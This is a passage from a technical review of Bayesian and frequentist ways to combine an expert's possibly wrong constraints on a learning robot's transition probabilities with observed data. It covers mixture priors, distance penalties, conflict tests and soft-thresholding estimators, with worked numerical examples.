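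The exact value of $w$ has a limited effect on the robot's choice. The same record gives an estimate of 0.52 at $w = 0.99$ and 0.65 at $w = 0.999$. The robot still prefers the shortcut after 20 attempts only when $w$ is around 0.9999.

Evidence against the constraint can grow without limit, but evidence for it can't, even if the constraint is true. Here $\pi_C$ is $\pi_U$ cut off at the bounds, so the Bayes factor for the constraint equals the posterior probability of the range under $\pi_U$ divided by its prior probability under $\pi_U$. That prior probability is 0.1 and the posterior probability can't exceed 1, so the Bayes factor can't exceed 10, and the constraint's probability can't rise above 99.5%.

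An expert who gives a range has not said how probable each value inside it is. Physical limits also leave this open, such as the fact that an X-ray specimen absorbs between 0 and 100% of the energy that hits it. *Constraints versus Priors* points out that Bayesian methods need a distribution over the range as well, and that the choice of distribution can change the estimates. For the robot, the density most favourable to the expert puts all the probability on 0.85, the permitted value that best explains the record. The Bayes factor is then 0.0044 and the constraint's probability is 7.7%, so no density within the range can make the constraint more probable than that.

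### An uncertain boundary

When an expert is surely right that a limit exists but vague about where it lies, the designer can treat the limit as unknown. Drew (2021), in *Estimateurs bayésiens et intervalles de crédibilité pour des moyennes normales ordonnées*, credits this idea to a 1976 paper by O'Hagan and Leonard. Drew gives the example of agronomists who strongly believe that one fertiliser outperforms another but could still collect data that contradict them.

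The mathematics is short. In the version by Marchand and Nicoleris (2018), in *Inference for a constrained parameter in presence of an uncertain constraint*, the parameter has a lower bound $a$, and $a$ has its own distribution. Let $G(p)$ be the probability that the bound lies below $p$. Averaging over $a$ gives

$$\pi(p \mid \text{data}) \propto L(p)\,\pi_U(p)\,G(p).$$

This is the unconstrained posterior multiplied by a weight $G$ that rises from 0 to 1. A hard bound is the special case in which $G$ jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point.

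The designer can instead treat the robot's lower limit of 0.85 as uncertain and give it a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05. After 10 successes in 20 attempts, the estimate is 0.79 and the robot stays on the shortcut. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.695 and the robot takes the other route. The data override the expert more gradually here than in the mixture, which discarded the expert's limit almost entirely, and the robot's route depends on the designer's guess about how imprecise the expert is.

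Marchand and Nicoleris's main example shows how the compromise changes with more data. Someone measures a quantity $\theta$ that is supposed to be at least 0 and gets $x$, with a normal error of standard deviation $\sigma$. The bound is normal around 0 with standard deviation $\sigma_a$. With no other prior information, the posterior mean is

$$x + c\,\sigma\,R\!\left(\frac{c\,x}{\sigma}\right),\qquad c = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma_a^2}},$$

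where $R$ is the standard normal density divided by the cumulative distribution function. Let $\sigma$ be 1 and suppose the measurement is −3. A hard bound ($c = 1$) turns it into an estimate of 0.28. With $c = 1/2$ the estimate is −2.03, which concedes most of the point. Averaging more measurements shrinks $\sigma$, so $c$ goes to zero and the estimate moves all the way to $x$.

Marchand and Nicoleris also compare the estimators by their average squared error. If the constraint is true, every estimator in the family beats the raw measurement, but the one with $c = 1/2$ gains less than the hard version over most of the permitted range. If the constraint is false, the $c = 1/2$ estimator still beats the raw measurement until $\theta$ falls to about −0.94, nearly one standard error on the wrong side. Drew extends the result to an uncertain ordering of two means, the kind of claim the agronomists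 make. This is encouraging for transition constraints, though the proofs cover normal measurements and estimation error, not success counts and reward.

A mixture can be seen as an extreme case of an uncertain boundary. Marchand and Nicoleris suggest giving the bound some probability of lying at the bottom of the parameter's natural range, where it excludes nothing. The posterior probability that it lies there then measures doubt that any constraint exists.

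### A penalty for distance

The third construction keeps the unconstrained prior and multiplies it by a factor that is 1 inside the constraint and decays outside. Duan, Young and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Constraint Relaxation*, use an exponential:

$$\pi(p) \propto \pi_U(p)\,\exp\!\big(-d(p)/\lambda\big),$$

where $d(p)$ is the distance from $p$ to the nearest permitted value and $\lambda$ sets the tolerance. Presman and Xu (2022), in *Distance-to-Set Priors and Constrained Bayesian Inference*, square the distance and use $\exp(-\rho\,d(p)^2/2)$, so a larger $\rho$ means a stricter constraint. Their main reason is computational. The squared version has no kink at the boundary, and samplers that follow the slope of the posterior work better without one.

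The kink also holds the estimate at 0.85 until there is enough evidence to move it. Below 0.85, the linear penalty adds a constant $1/\lambda$ to the slope of the log posterior. If half of $n$ attempts succeed, the log likelihood adds $-n(p-0.5)/(p(1-p))$, which is $-2.75n$ at 0.85. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty adds 100, so the most probable value stays at exactly 0.85 for the first 36 attempts. It then falls, reaching 0.7 at attempt 105, and after that its distance from 0.5 shrinks roughly as $25/n$.

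The same calculation explains an example from Duan and colleagues, which uses normal data with variance 1, a constraint that the mean is below 1, and a true mean of 1.2. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the relaxed posterior stays close to the posterior under the hard constraint at small and moderate sample sizes, then moves toward the true mean. The data outweigh the penalty once $0.2n$ exceeds 100, which takes 500 observations. After 1,000 observations, the most probable value is about 1.1, halfway between the bound and the true mean.

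A squared penalty lets the data move the estimate past the boundary from the first observation, because its slope is zero there, but it pulls the estimate back harder the further out it goes. In one of Presman and Xu's examples, a regression has two coefficients that are supposed to lie inside a circle of radius 1, but the true pair is 1.4 from the centre. With 100 observations and $\rho = 1{,}000$, a setting they chose to enforce the constraint tightly, the 95% interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.99 to −0.54, which excludes the true value of −1.295.

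Much of this literature relaxes hard constraints because they are awkward to compute with, rather than because they might be false. Duan, Cho and Yin (2026), in *Relaxation of Projected Prior with Continuous Gap Shrinkage*, compare this relaxation with variable selection in regression, where smooth priors often replace exact mixtures for speed. They also describe priors that project every forbidden value onto the constraint set. Projection has computational advantages, but it can't help the robot, because it would change every value below 0.85 to 0.85.

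This difference in purpose matters when somebody borrows a method. Rosen and Xu (2026), in *Constrained Weighted Bayesian Bootstrap*, point out that a fixed penalty loses influence as observations accumulate, and the posterior's spread becomes that of an ordinary unconstrained analysis. They consider this a drawback because they want to enforce the constraint. They analyse, as one remedy, a penalty that grows in proportion to the sample size. This preserves the influence of a true constraint, but it also means that a false one permanently stops the estimate partway to the value the data support. With a squared penalty of $\rho = 50n$, the robot's estimate would settle at about 0.81, however many failures it recorded.

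Presman and Xu's rule for choosing $\rho$ can cause a related problem. They prove that, among all distributions with a given expected squared distance from the constraint, the relaxed posterior is the closest to the unconstrained posterior in KL divergence. A designer can therefore pick a tolerable distance and solve for $\rho$. This is a sensible way to choose $\rho$ once, but if the designer solved for it again after every batch of data, the distance would stay fixed and the data could never move the estimate further than that from the constraint.

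If the penalty for breaking a constraint stays fixed, theory suggests that enough data can override it. *Proximal R2 Priors for Structured Variance Allocation* (2026) proves, for regressions whose number of terms grows with the data, that inference with a smoothed constrained prior still converges on the truth when the truth breaks the favoured pattern. The proof needs regularity conditions but works for any positive amount of smoothing. In learned models of physical systems, *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (2026) shows that softening a conservation law with a squared penalty is the same as using a normal prior that is tighter in the directions that break the law, so the data can outweigh it like any other prior. Neither result establishes how long it takes for the data to override the constraint.

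### What sets the speed

If the true rate is 0.5, each attempt provides on average 0.337 nats of evidence against the bound 0.85 (this is the KL divergence, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7). For a given value to overtake 0.85, this evidence has to add up to more than the log prior ratio, which is the logarithm of the prior density at 0.85 divided by the density at that value. The table gives the log prior ratio for 0.5 under each construction, assuming that half of all attempts succeed. The last row is the single Beta distribution obtained by reading the expert's range as 99% certain.

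| Prior | Price of 0.5, in nats | Estimate after 20 attempts | Attempts until it falls below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, $w = 0.95$ | 5 | 0.505 | 8 |
| Uncertain bound, s.d. 0.05 | 27 | 0.79 | about 70 |
| Linear penalty, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 35 | 0.85 | about 100 |
| Squared penalty, $\rho = 1{,}000$ | 61 | 0.81 | about 155 |
| Single Beta(244, 28) | 96 | 0.87 | about 270 |

This order depends on where each prior puts its probability outside the expert's range, rather than on the total it puts there. The linear penalty leaves 17% of its prior probability outside the range, almost four times the mixture's 4.5%, but the data take more than ten times as long to override it because nearly all of that 17% lies right beside the bounds. The mixture spreads its 4.5% evenly, so its penalty is the same 5 nats for a true value of 0.8, 0.5 or 0.1. A designer who fears that the expert may be badly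 wrong needs some prior weight far from the constraint, which is also why robust Bayesian work uses heavy-tailed priors.

The result also depends on the penalty's settings. A looser linear penalty with $\lambda = 0.05$ amounts to only 7 nats and gives an estimate of 0.69 after 20 attempts. But it leaves 45% of the prior probability outside the range, so the agent makes much less use of the expert's knowledge when the expert is right.

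Small errors in a constraint take far more data to overrule than large ones. If the true rate is 0.8, each attempt provides on average only about 0.009 nats of evidence against the expert's 0.85. For a small gap, the divergence is roughly the square of the gap divided by $2p(1-p)$, so halving the expert's error quadruples the number of attempts needed to expose it. Under the mixture, the constraint still has a probability of 93% after 80 successes in 100 attempts, and that probability falls below one half only after about 350 attempts at the same success rate.

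Penalties do better in this case. After those 100 attempts, the squared penalty gives an estimate of about 0.83, and the mixture gives 0.86. The mixture tends to switch between following the expert's claim and ignoring it, whereas a penalty lets the estimate shift gradually towards the data. Neither estimate changes the robot's route here, and where a small error does change it, each mistaken trip is only slightly worse than the best route.

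Mao and Lebanon (2012) compared hard and soft versions of false constraints in *Domain Knowledge Uncertainty and Probabilistic Parameter Constraints*. They drew data from five outcomes with probabilities 1/12, 1/6, 1/6, 1/4 and 1/3, then told the learner that each of the first three was at least as likely as each of the last two, when in fact each was less likely. Their soft version requires the Dirichlet prior to give each statement a probability of at least 0.95 and leaves the prior's counts otherwise free. The false hard constraints made the estimates much worse than using no constraints, but the soft ones did almost as well as using none. When the statements were true, both versions beat the unconstrained estimate. Simulations with normal means and with linear regression gave the same pattern.

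A claim held with 95% confidence is not always easy to overturn. A very weak prior can give high probability to a one-sided claim. Beta(1, 0.027), for example, gives a 95% probability to success rates above 0.85 but is worth only about one imaginary attempt, and the robot's record would move its mean to 0.52. For the two-sided range from 0.85 to 0.95, a single Beta distribution needs well over a hundred imaginary attempts to reach the same confidence. Orderings, which Mao and Lebanon tested on the five outcomes, resemble the one-sided claim, but a narrow interval may be much harder for the data to overrule.

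### Checking for a conflict

A designer may want to know when the expert and the data disagree, in addition to having the estimate adjust. In 1980 George Box proposed using the prior to predict the data, then checking how surprising the actual data are under that prediction. In 2006 Evans and Moshonov refined the check by applying it only to a summary containing all the information the data provide about the parameter. The robot's summary is the number of successes. The order of successes and failures carries no information about $p$, but it can reveal a faulty likelihood, as with the locked door.

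With a uniform density on the expert's range, the prior probability of a result as improbable as 10 successes in 20 is about 4 in 100,000, so that record clearly conflicts with the prior. If the prior is a mixture, the designer should run this check on the constrained part alone. The whole mixture already allows for the expert being wrong, so checking it gives 2.6% for the same record, which then looks only mildly surprising.

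Duan and colleagues mention another warning sign that is easy to check. When the data contradict a constraint, the relaxed estimate depends heavily on $\lambda$. On the robot's record, $\lambda$ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 give estimates of 0.85, 0.69 and 0.60. If the robot had succeeded 18 times in 20, the estimate would have stayed between 0.86 and 0.90 for any $\lambda$.

Box's check is meant to be applied once, to a finished dataset. A learning agent applies it after every trial, and each application is another chance of a false alarm. If the true rate lies exactly on the edge of the permitted range, an agent that keeps testing at a 5% threshold is certain to eventually reject the constraint, even though it is true.

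A different statistic avoids this. Divide the unconstrained average likelihood by the best likelihood that any permitted value achieves:

$$E_n = \frac{m_U}{\max_{p \in C} L(p)}.$$

Suppose the constraint is true and the real rate is $p_0$. The denominator is then at least $L(p_0)$, so $E_n$ is never larger than $m_U/L(p_0)$. This second ratio starts at 1 and is never negative, and its expected value after the next attempt always equals its current value. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a quantity has at most a 1 in $k$ chance of ever reaching $k$ times its starting value. So a robot that rejects the constraint when $E_n$ reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true one, however often it checks $E_n$ and however it decides when to try the shortcut.

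On the robot's record, $E_n$ is about 227. If half the attempts succeed, $E_n$ passes 20 by the fourteenth attempt, but if the true success rate is 0.8, the alarm takes about 700 attempts. The test gives weaker evidence against the expert than the mixture does, with its Bayes factor of about 1,400 to 1 on the same record, because the test compares the alternative with the best-fitting value in the expert's range instead of an average over that range. But the test needs no value for $w$ and no density inside the constraint. Without attempts, $E_n$ stays at 1, so the test can't help a robot that a pessimistic expert has kept off the shortcut.

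After an alarm, the designer still has to choose an estimate. What statisticians call a pre-test estimator drops the constraint if the test rejects it and keeps it otherwise. This is one of several ways to combine the estimates made with and without the constraint.

### When the alternative is too vague

The Bayes factor compares the constraint with an alternative, and a poor alternative can make a false constraint look good. Dennis Lindley and Maurice Bartlett described the effect in 1957. Suppose a claim says that a mean is exactly 0, and the alternative is a normal prior around 0 with standard deviation $\tau$. If $n$ measurements with error $\sigma$ have an average that lies $z$ standard errors from 0, the Bayes factor for the claim is

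$$\sqrt{1+\frac{n\tau^2}{\sigma^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{n\tau^2}{\sigma^2+n\tau^2}\right).$$

Making $\tau$ larger increases the first factor without limit, while the second never falls below $e^{-z^2/2}$. A designer who chooses a huge $\tau$ to seem open-minded therefore ends up supporting the claim, whatever the measurements.

The effect is small for the shortcut robot because success rates must lie between 0 and 1, but it is still noticeable for exact claims. Suppose the expert says the rate is exactly 0.85, and the robot then succeeds 820 times in 1,000. A conventional test rejects the claim at the 1% level. But the Bayes factor is about 1.15 in favour of the claim over a uniform alternative, because most of the alternative's probability is on rates that the data rule out.

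The effect becomes severe when an action has many possible outcomes. For a move that can end in any of 12 cells, a common default is a Dirichlet prior with every count set to 1. This seemingly neutral prior gives less than one chance in a billion that the intended cell has a probability between 0.85 and 0.95. A constraint to that range can therefore gain a Bayes factor of over a billion. If the true probability is 0.8, the mixture needs about 2,000 attempts, instead of 350, to bring the constraint's probability below one half.

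Designers can remedy this by putting the alternative on the quantity that the constraint is about. They make the intended cell's probability uniform between 0 and 1 and divide the remainder among the other cells, which brings the largest possible Bayes factor back down to 10. A more realistic alternative also helps with the exact claim. Restricting the alternative to rates above 0.7 changes the Bayes factor from 1.15 to about 0.35. Because this freedom lets designers tune the answer, they should fix the alternative before seeing the data. The test based on $E_n$ is safer in this respect because its guarantee against false alarms holds for any alternative chosen in advance, although a vague one lowers $m_U$ and delays the alarm.

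### One doubt for all states, or one for each

The robot's expert made a claim about one shortcut, but in a larger MDP a similar claim may cover hundreds of states. The designer then has to choose between one mixture weight for all of them and a separate weight for each. For example, an expert might say that ten corridors all have success rates between 0.85 and 0.95.

Suppose first that the robot has tried each of the ten corridors four times and got through twice. With separate weights, each corridor's constraint still has a probability of 83%, because four attempts are little evidence. A shared weight lets the robot combine the evidence from all ten corridors. The ten Bayes factors multiply, and the probability that the expert is right falls to about 1 in 46,000.

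Suppose the expert is right about nine corridors and wrong about one. The robot has succeeded 18 times in 20 in each of the nine, and 10 times in 20 in the last. Separate weights handle this well, leaving the bad corridor's constraint at 1.3% and the others at 99%. With a shared weight, the combined evidence gives odds of about 56,000 to 1 for the expert, so the robot still estimates the bad corridor's success rate at 0.86. But after 100 attempts in the bad corridor, half of them successful, the evidence there outweighs everything else and the robot drops the constraint everywhere. Its estimate for an eleventh corridor that it has never tried then falls from 0.9 to 0.5, even though the expert was right about nine of the first ten.

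A standard compromise is a hierarchical prior, which gives each corridor its own indicator of whether the constraint holds there but draws all the indicators from a common reliability $r$ that the robot also learns. Let $r$ start as Beta(1.9, 0.1), which has a mean of 0.95. If the robot finds that the constraint holds in nine corridors and fails in one, the probability that it holds in an eleventh is $10.9/12$, or 91%. If the constraint fails in all ten, that probability is $1.9/12$, or 16%. The robot can therefore reject one of an expert's claims and keep the rest, but it trusts the expert less when many of the claims are wrong.

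But the hierarchical prior also requires choosing the total of the counts in the prior for $r$, which determines how quickly one corridor's failure affects the rest. The right total depends on how the expert is likely to be wrong. An expert who timed every corridor with the same faulty instrument will be wrong about all of them together, which favours a shared weight. If each figure came from a separate survey, the errors are more likely to be independent.

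## How should constrained and unconstrained estimates be combined?

A mixture prior requires the designer to state a probability that the constraint is true, and the designer may have no good basis for choosing one. Some statisticians avoid specifying this probability by computing one estimate with the constraint and one without, measuring how far apart they are, and combining them with a rule whose worst-case error is known in advance.

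### Precision against bias

Suppose a robot moves around a grid, and its designer believes that a move succeeds equally often in every cell. The robot has made 100 moves, 41 of them from one cell, and needs to estimate the success rate there. The unconstrained estimate uses only those 41 moves. The constrained estimate pools all 100, so it is more precise. But if the cell differs from the others, the constrained estimate is biased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment would differ from the cell's true success rate.

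Mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, counts both faults. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias. Write $\hat\theta_U$ and $\hat\theta_C$ for the unconstrained and constrained estimates, $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_C$ for their standard errors, and $b$ for the bias of the constrained one. Then

$$\text{MSE}(\hat\theta_U) = \sigma_U^2, \qquad \text{MSE}(\hat\theta_C) = \sigma_C^2 + b^2,$$

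and the constrained estimate is better whenever $b^2$ is less than $\sigma_U^2 - \sigma_C^2$. If 72% of all moves succeed, the two standard errors are about 0.070 and 0.045, so the constrained estimate is better as long as its bias is below 0.054 in either direction. A constraint can therefore be false and still improve the estimate.

The robot doesn't know $b$, but the observed difference $D = \hat\theta_C - \hat\theta_U$ gives a noisy estimate of it. When the constrained estimate makes full use of the data, as pooling does here, the variance of the difference is $\sigma_D^2 = \sigma_U^2 - \sigma_C^2$. This is also the square of the bias at which the robot should switch from one estimate to the other, so at that point the size of the bias and the standard error of $D$ are both 0.054.

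If $b$ were known, the best weighted average would give the unconstrained estimate the weight

$$w = \frac{b^2}{b^2+\sigma_D^2}.$$

Replacing $b$ with the observed $D$ gives the weight $T^2/(T^2+1)$, where $T = D/\sigma_D$. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) study a plug-in rule of this type in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* and prove that its error is at most a fixed multiple of the unconstrained estimate's error, however large the bias.

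But no rule, including this one, beats the unconstrained estimate at every possible bias. Oberst and colleagues argue that the "constrained estimate" could be an arbitrary constant. An expert who gives the shortcut robot an exact figure of 0.9 supplies such a constant. A rule that always improved on the data by using one would contradict Charles Stein's 1956 result that no estimator of a single normal mean always has a lower mean squared error than the sample average. Oberst and colleagues therefore suggest comparing rules by their bias threshold, the largest bias at which a rule still does better than the unconstrained estimate.

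### A cap on the worst case

Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed a way to make the trade explicit in 1952. The statistician has a prior but does not fully trust it, so she minimises the average error under the prior, subject to a cap on the error in the worst case:

$$\text{minimise} \int \text{MSE}(b)\,\pi(b)\,db \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_b \text{MSE}(b) \le (1+k)\,\sigma_U^2 .$$

She has to use the unconstrained estimate when $k = 0$, and she gets the ordinary Bayes estimate when there is no cap. For caps in between, the solution is the Bayes estimate under a mixture of the original prior and a distribution concentrated on the worst cases. This resembles the mixture priors that let data override a constraint, except that the cap determines the mixing weight and the designer never states how much to trust the expert.

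Bickel (1984), in *Parametric Robustness*, applied the idea to a small model nested inside a larger one. The estimate should do as well as possible if the small model is true, at a small price in worst-case error if only the larger one is. *Introduction to Three Papers on Robustness*, a later commentary, notes that the problem has no explicit solution. Bickel's approximate answers are related to a family of estimates that Bradley Efron and Carl Morris had studied in 1971. They start from the constrained estimate and add a correction by soft thresholding, which works as follows:

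$$\hat\theta_S = \begin{cases} \hat\theta_C & \text{if } |D| \le \lambda\sigma_D,\\ \hat\theta_U + \lambda\sigma_D & \text{if } D > \lambda\sigma_D,\\ \hat\theta_U - \lambda\sigma_D & \text{if } D < -\lambda\sigma_D.\end{cases}$$

The rule uses the constrained estimate if the two estimates differ by at most $\lambda$ standard errors of their difference. Otherwise, it shifts the unconstrained estimate towards the constrained one by $\lambda$ of those standard errors. The mean squared error rises with the size of the bias and levels off at $\sigma_U^2 + \lambda^2\sigma_D^2$, so capping it at $(1+k)\sigma_U^2$ gives the threshold $\lambda = \sqrt{k}\,\sigma_U/\sigma_D$.

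The shortcut robot can use this. The expert's exact figure has no sampling error, so $\sigma_D$ equals $\sigma_U$, which is 0.112 after 10 successes in 20 attempts. If the designer tolerates a worst-case error 50% above that of simple counting, $\lambda$ is 0.71 and the estimate is 0.58, so the robot takes the safe route. The estimate would be the same if the expert had said 0.85 or 0.99, because once the disagreement is large the claim affects only the direction of the shift. After 100 attempts, half of them successful, the estimate is 0.535. The expert's weight is 20% after 20 attempts and 9% after 100, although the designer chose only how much extra error to risk and did not set the weights directly.

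### Adapting to an unknown bias

The choice of cap is still subjective. Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2024), in *Adapting to Misspecification*, replace the cap with a comparison against a hypothetical oracle that knows a bound $B$ on the size of the bias, but not the bias itself or its sign. The oracle uses the estimator with the lowest worst-case error over all biases between $-B$ and $B$. This lowest error, $R^*(B)$, rises from $\sigma_C^2$ when $B = 0$, meaning the constraint is known to be true, to $\sigma_U^2$ when $B$ is infinite.

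An estimator that isn't told $B$ must do worse for at least some values of $B$. The adaptation regret at $B$ is the ratio

$$A(B,\hat\theta) = \frac{\max_{|b|\le B}\text{MSE}_b(\hat\theta)}{R^*(B)},$$

and the optimally adaptive estimator makes the largest value of this ratio, over all $B$, as small as possible. A regret of 1.44, for example, means that the estimator's worst-case error is 44% above that of somebody who knew the bound.

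To find this estimator, Armstrong and colleagues divide the error at each bias $b$ by $R^*(|b|)$, which turns the task into an ordinary worst-case problem. They solve it numerically by searching for the least favourable prior, the distribution over biases that makes the problem hardest. The optimally adaptive estimator is the Bayes estimate under this prior, which is symmetric around zero and puts less weight on larger biases. If the prior is instead the least favourable one for a fixed $B$, the error of the Bayes estimate grows without limit as the real bias increases beyond $B$.

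The solution depends on the data only through $T$ and the ratio $\sigma_C^2/\sigma_U^2$, so Armstrong and colleagues could tabulate it in advance. They also found that soft thresholding comes very close to it, with a threshold of roughly

$$\lambda \approx 0.45 - 0.24\,\ln\frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_U^2}.$$

Their main example is a study of newspapers and voter turnout in US presidential elections between 1868 and 1928. A standard regression estimates that an additional newspaper raised turnout by 0.26 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09. The regression can be biased if newspapers had different effects in different counties and years, because it may then give some of those effects negative weight. A more robust method gives 0.43, with a standard error of 0.14. The ratio of the variances is 0.41 and the best soft threshold is 0.64. The gap between the two estimates has a standard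 error of 0.107, so the combined estimate is about $0.43 - 0.64\times0.107 = 0.36$. The optimally adaptive estimate is also 0.36. A conventional pre-test keeps the regression estimate, because the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors.

The table compares the rules in this setting, with the unconstrained estimate's mean squared error set to 1. The first column follows from the error formulas, and the other two from the results of Armstrong and colleagues.

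| Estimator | Error if the constraint is true | Largest error at any bias | Largest excess over the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1 | 1 | 145% |
| Constrained | 0.41 | unlimited | unlimited |
| Pre-test at 1.96 | 0.58 | 1.87 | 134% |
| Plug-in weight | 0.69 | 1.15 | 68% |
| Soft thresholding at 0.64 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 46% |
| Optimally adaptive | 0.59 | 1.39 | 44% |

The paper's introductory example gives the pre-test's excess as 118% instead of 134%, but a direct calculation agrees with the larger figure. With either figure, the pre-test does worst at moderate biases. When the bias is about two standard errors, the test misses it roughly half the time, and the estimate then has the full bias. In return, the pre-test's error when the constraint is true is only slightly lower than soft thresholding's, at 0.58 against 0.60.

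Soft thresholding looks like the best practical choice here. Its regret is almost the same as the optimal rule's, its largest error is lower, and it needs no numerical table. A designer who cares more about the worst case might prefer the plug-in weight, which lowers the largest error from 1.25 to 1.15 but benefits less when the constraint is true.

### A success rate shared by all cells

Armstrong and colleagues apply their method to economic data and do not discuss transition probabilities. The grid robot example here is an illustration that nobody has tested on a learning agent. Suppose 25 of the 41 moves from the cell succeeded, and 72 of all 100 moves did. The two estimates, 0.61 and 0.72, differ by 0.11. The standard error of that difference, calculated from the pooled rate, is 0.054, so the estimates are 2.05 standard errors apart. The pre-test therefore rejects the constraint and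 returns 0.61. Soft thresholding adds $0.64\times0.054$ to 0.61 and returns 0.644.

Suppose that one of the 16 failures in the cell had been a success. The unconstrained estimate becomes 0.63 and the constrained estimate 0.73. They are 1.80 standard errors apart, so the pre-test accepts the constraint and its estimate rises to 0.73. The soft-thresholding estimate changes to 0.668. If crossing the cell successfully gives a reward of 1 and a safe way round gives 0.7, a robot that uses the pre-test switches to crossing the cell because one move had a different outcome.

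Soft thresholding also beats counting over the widest range of bias. In this cell it does so up to a bias of about 0.080, compared with 0.054 for the constrained estimate and only about 0.045 for the pre-test.

The newspaper threshold of 0.64 also applies here because a cell's variance ratio is its share of all the moves, which is 0.41 here, as it was for the newspapers. Most cells in a large grid have a much smaller share. For a cell with 2% of the moves, the recommended threshold is about 1.39, and the worst-case error is 2.9 times that of counting alone. Armstrong and colleagues report that the largest possible gain from soft thresholding exceeds the largest possible loss as long as the variance ratio is above 0.14. Hardly any cells in a grid of several hundred would meet that condition.

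Armstrong and colleagues give an extreme example. A simple regression puts the return to a year of schooling at 7.1%, with a standard error of 0.03 percentage points, but it may be biased because more able people stay in school longer. A robust method that avoids this bias gives 10.2%, with a standard error of 2.39 points. If the regression is unbiased, the robust method's error is more than 6,000 times the oracle's. Both adaptive rules avoid such regret by returning the regression's 7.1%, but their error could then be more than five times that of the robust estimate. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that a sceptic would accept this. If the extra error is capped at 50%, the two rules return 8.0% and 8.5%.

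An expert's exact figure is a more extreme case. It has no sampling error, so an oracle that knows the figure is right makes no error, and any estimate that sometimes departs from the figure has infinite regret. That is why the shortcut robot had to use a cap. Adaptation works best when the constraint pools a moderate amount of other data. For sparse cells or exact claims, the designer again has to decide how much extra error to tolerate.

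The choice of threshold can matter more than the choice between soft thresholding and pre-testing. *Introducing the b-value* (Lin, Bickel and Ding, 2026) recommends soft thresholding, partly because its worst-case error is lower, but uses a default threshold of 1.96 for both rules. For the cell with 41 moves, soft thresholding at 1.96 gives an estimate of 0.715 from the original record. Its error can reach 3.3 times that of counting alone, compared with 1.87 times for the pre-test. Soft thresholding's advantage in the table depends on its lower threshold.

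### Many estimates at once

Stein's negative result holds for one quantity, or two. With three or more, a combined estimate can have a lower total error than the unconstrained ones at every possible bias. Edwin Green and William Strawderman used this in 1991 to combine unbiased estimates with possibly biased ones. In the simplest case there are $k$ unconstrained estimates, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and an independent list of $k$ constrained ones. The rule moves every unconstrained estimate the same fraction of the way towards its constrained counterpart:

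$$\text{fraction} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{(k-2)\,\sigma^2}{\sum_i D_i^2}\right).$$

If the constraint is nearly right, the differences $D_i$ are mostly noise, their sum of squares is small, and the fraction is large. If the constraint is badly wrong, the fraction is close to zero.

The guarantee covers only the total error across components. In the ten-corridor example, nine corridors had 18 successes in 20 and the last had 10 in 20. Suppose the expert now claims a success rate of exactly 0.9. With the sampling variance that this rate implies, each estimate moves a fraction 0.225 of the way toward 0.9, so the estimate for the last corridor rises from 0.5 to 0.59. If that corridor's true rate is 0.5, shrinkage has made its estimate worse. Over many datasets, the other nine corridors would gain more than the tenth loses. But as Oberst and colleagues point out, the rule does not dominate for any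 single component, and a robot that has to use the tenth corridor does not benefit from a lower total error.

Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing*, extend this idea by using all the estimates together to learn how large the biases usually are. If the biases come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $A$, the best weight on each unconstrained estimate is $A/(A+\sigma_D^2)$. This is the weight an informed statistician would use for a single bias, with the average squared bias $A$ in place of $b^2$. In the ten corridors, $A$ is estimated to be about 0.0115, so the weight is 0.72 and the estimate for the last corridor is 0.61.

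A normal distribution fits these corridors' biases badly, since nine are near zero and one is huge. Ling and colleagues mainly use a method that assumes no particular shape and finds the distribution that best explains the observed differences. Here it would put nine tenths of the probability at zero and one tenth at the large bias. The robot would then keep 0.9 for the nine corridors and use 0.5 for the last, much as it would with a hierarchical prior. The method assumes that the corridors' biases all come from the same distribution. It also needs enough corridors to learn that distribution, and ten would be very few in a less tidy example.

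### Intervals are harder than estimates

Many agents need more than a single number. Sunmola's optimistic agents, for instance, act on the most favourable value within an interval. For a single quantity, a constraint that appears to be true can't safely shorten that interval by much. Armstrong and colleagues cite a proof that any interval with guaranteed coverage at every bias must be, on average, nearly as long as the interval around the unconstrained estimate, even when the bias is zero.

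Ignoring this leads to overconfidence. In the newspaper example, a researcher who lets a pre-test decide which 95% interval to report can end up with one that covers the truth only 67% of the time. If she instead centres an interval of the unconstrained width on the soft-thresholding estimate, coverage is between 93% and 98%, depending on the bias. That is a reasonable trade-off, but since the interval is no shorter, an agent can use a doubtful constraint to improve its best guess but not to explore less with the same guarantee.

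Lin and colleagues suggest reporting a series of intervals, one for each assumed limit on the bias. Their b-value is the limit at which a conclusion stops being statistically significant. For the grid robot, if the constraint is true, the designer can conclude from the pooled rate of 0.72 that the cell's success rate is above 0.6, which the cell's own 41 moves are not enough to establish. The b-value for that conclusion is about 0.046, and the designer can judge whether a bias of that size is plausible. With many parallel estimates, Ling and colleagues do obtain shorter intervals, because they require coverage only on average over the distribution of biases, not at every bias.

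### From estimates to decisions

The theory of adaptation treats both estimates as normally distributed with known variances. That approximation is fair for 41 moves with a success rate near 0.7, but poor for a cell with three moves or an outcome that occurs 1% of the time, which are the cases where a constraint could help most. The theory is also limited to estimating a single number. If a move has three possible outcomes and the agent soft-thresholds each probability separately, the shifts have different sizes and the results may not add up to 1. The agent would then have to rescale them, and the guarantees don't cover the rescaled values.

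A lower squared error doesn't always lead to a better action. Suppose a shortcut's true success rate is 0.75 and the safe route earns 0.7. An estimate of 0.68 is much closer to the truth than an estimate of 0.95, but with it the robot would take the safe route even though the shortcut is better. On Sunmola's small grid, by contrast, even a very bad estimate would have changed few actions. Ideally, an agent would combine estimates to limit lost reward, which depends on where each estimate lies relative to the points at which the best action changes.

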